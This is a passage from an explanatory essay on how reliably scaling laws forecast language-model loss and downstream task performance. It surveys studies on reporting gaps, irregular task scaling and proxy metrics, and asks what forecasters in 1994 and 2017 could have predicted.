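Even a power law that forecasts well may not be the best description. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* used DeepMind's 2022 training runs to compare a power law with a formula that lets the line bend on logarithmic axes. It fitted both to models with up to 4 billion parameters. On larger models, the power law had an average error of 1.34% and the curved formula 0.79%. Since the researchers already had the results when they compared the formulas, this is weaker evidence than a forecast made in advance.

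### What the published studies leave out

The successful forecasts used the same training method for the small models and the large one. Comparisons between studies have been less successful, as the dispute over OpenAI's allocation rule showed. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that the promise of predicting large-scale results from small ones "proved difficult to keep".

Incomplete reporting makes disagreements hard to resolve. Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers on scaling for the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations and checked what each one reported.

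| What the paper contains | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| A fitted scaling law | 45 |
| A description of the training setup | 40 |
| Definitions of the variables | 36 |
| A description of the evaluation | 29 |
| A description of how the curve was fitted | 28 |
| Code for the analysis | 19 |
| The measurements or the trained models | 17 |

The 45 papers with a fitted law show that power laws are a popular way to describe scaling, but not that they forecast it well. Only 13 of the 51 papers trained models with more than 2 billion parameters. Of the papers that reported how many measurements they used for each fit, most used fewer than 50. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how far beyond its measurements a scaling law remains accurate.

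Researchers can test a formula on existing data by fitting it without the largest runs, then checking its predictions against them. Bryant and Liu did this with four experiments of their own and five published collections of language-model runs, holding out the runs with the most compute in one test and those with the most data in another. Such tests require published measurements, which about two-thirds of the surveyed papers did not provide.

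### What a model will be able to do

A smooth fall in loss can produce a sudden rise in a test score. Suppose an answer is correct only if the model gets 20 tokens in a row right. If it gets each token right 80% of the time, it will answer about 1% of the questions correctly, but at 95% per token it will answer 36% correctly. A score that gives partial credit would rise more gradually, though for some tasks a sudden jump remains under every measure researchers have tried.

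Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how often task scores change predictably with loss. They took 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Scores improved smoothly enough to extrapolate on 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, scores variously fell as models improved, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated widely or showed no trend.

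The results also depended on which text the researchers used to measure loss. On a conversational question-answering test, one set of training data looked better when they measured loss on web pages, and another looked better when they measured it on computer code, even though the models and their test scores were the same.

Lourie and colleagues then compared ten tasks that appeared in two separate studies and found clearly different trends for three of them. One of the three, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in only one study because the models in the other covered too narrow a range of losses. Some of the irregularity therefore comes from the experiments rather than the abilities themselves. Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods may eventually make task scores more predictable.

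*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* disputes the pessimistic view. It predicts accuracy directly from training compute, without first predicting the loss. When the ratio of tokens to parameters was fixed, a two-constant formula described the results for models of up to 17 billion parameters. The two findings are compatible if scores are predictable only for some tasks and under closely controlled conditions.

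Other researchers look for a better early signal than overall loss. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses measures based on expert solutions to the task. The researchers fitted the relationship between these measures and accuracy over the first 80,000 steps of a training run, then forecast accuracy at 1.4 million steps. Across ten benchmarks, these measures predicted accuracy better than loss or compute did. But the test followed one 7-billion-parameter model through training, so it does not show that the method can predict a larger model's accuracy.

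Forecasters can't extrapolate from the score of a small model that fails every problem on a test. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) gives models hints so that small ones can solve some of the problems. It fits an S-shaped curve to accuracy as a function of both compute and the amount of help, then uses the curve to predict how larger models will do without hints. It tests this method on the Delphi models with a set of school mathematics problems.

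*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the scores that the best models can reach with a given amount of training compute. Using about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026, the researchers fitted a boundary to the older ones and checked it on later releases. On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models under the boundary was within 2% of the expected share. In mathematics, newer models kept exceeding the boundary.

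The exception matters because AI has since advanced most in mathematics. Anyone who relied on the relationship between compute and mathematics scores in older models would have expected too little from newer ones. The boundary could not account for later improvements in post-training, which raised scores without requiring more pretraining compute.

### What a reader could have forecast in 1994

A careful reader of the Bell Labs paper in 1994 could have predicted how far additional training data would lower the error of digit-recognition networks, and could reasonably have guessed that other tasks would have similar curves.

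A reader of the early learning-curve research would probably have been too optimistic about how fast language models would improve with more data. The measured exponents for digit recognition were between 0.6 and 0.9, and the theories of the time gave at least 0.5. Ten times as much data removes 68% of the reducible error if the exponent is 0.5, but only 20% if it is 0.095, the value OpenAI later measured for language.

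The same reader might have been too pessimistic about the eventual limit, because the paper had no law for model size and so gave no reason to expect steady gains from making networks thousands of times larger.

The early learning-curve work also did not address the value of predicting text. A reader could have foreseen better machines for reading checks and zip codes, but the learning curves gave no reason to expect that a text predictor could translate, write programs or prove theorems.

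### What a reader could have forecast in 2017

Loss was much easier to forecast by the end of 2017. Compute increased roughly 260-fold between OpenAI's largest scaling experiment and GPT-3. For that increase, the exponent of 0.039 implied by Baidu's word models predicts a 19% drop in loss, while OpenAI's 2020 law predicts 24%. A reader who worked out Baidu's exponent would have been roughly right, although GPT-3 was a different type of network from Baidu's models.

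It would still have been reasonable to give the curve only an even chance of continuing that far, because Baidu's largest runs had drifted above it and the team had not tested any long-range forecasts.

The usefulness of the lower loss was far harder to predict. Starting from 2.3 nats, a 19% drop raises the typical probability of the correct token from 10% to about 16%. The 2017 measurements did not link that change to new abilities, and no one had yet shown that a language model could learn a task from a few examples in its input.

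A reader in 2017 could therefore have justified a moderately larger language model by its benefits for speech recognition or translation. To justify one that cost hundreds of times as much, the reader would also have had to believe that small reductions in loss would bring broad and valuable abilities. That turned out to be right, but the learning curves did not establish it.

### Hindsight and the curves that stopped

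The language-model curve is easy to pick out in hindsight, but few people extended it at the time. It was one of many trends, and a good fit to past measurements could not show which would last. OpenAI's 2018 trend in training compute and its 2020 rule for dividing a compute budget also looked regular, but the first soon slowed and the second failed at larger budgets.

Researchers have also tended to overlook learning curves in which error rises with more data. Viering and Loog trace the first example to 1989, yet they found later papers that still treated steady improvement as conventional wisdom. A researcher who expects a smooth curve may take a bump for a mistake and retune the model until the bump disappears. Sometimes retuning is correct, as with the small neural networks whose curves improved after rescaling, but it also removes evidence against the expected shape.

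Selection affects the record of abilities in the same way. Scaling would seem to predict abilities very well in a history that covered only the 18 regular tasks Lourie and colleagues found, and poorly in one that covered only the other 28. Nobody knows how many failed forecasts researchers left unpublished, but the share of successes in the literature probably overstates how often extrapolation works. Registering forecasts in advance, as was done for Delphi, avoids this problem only if researchers also publish the failures.
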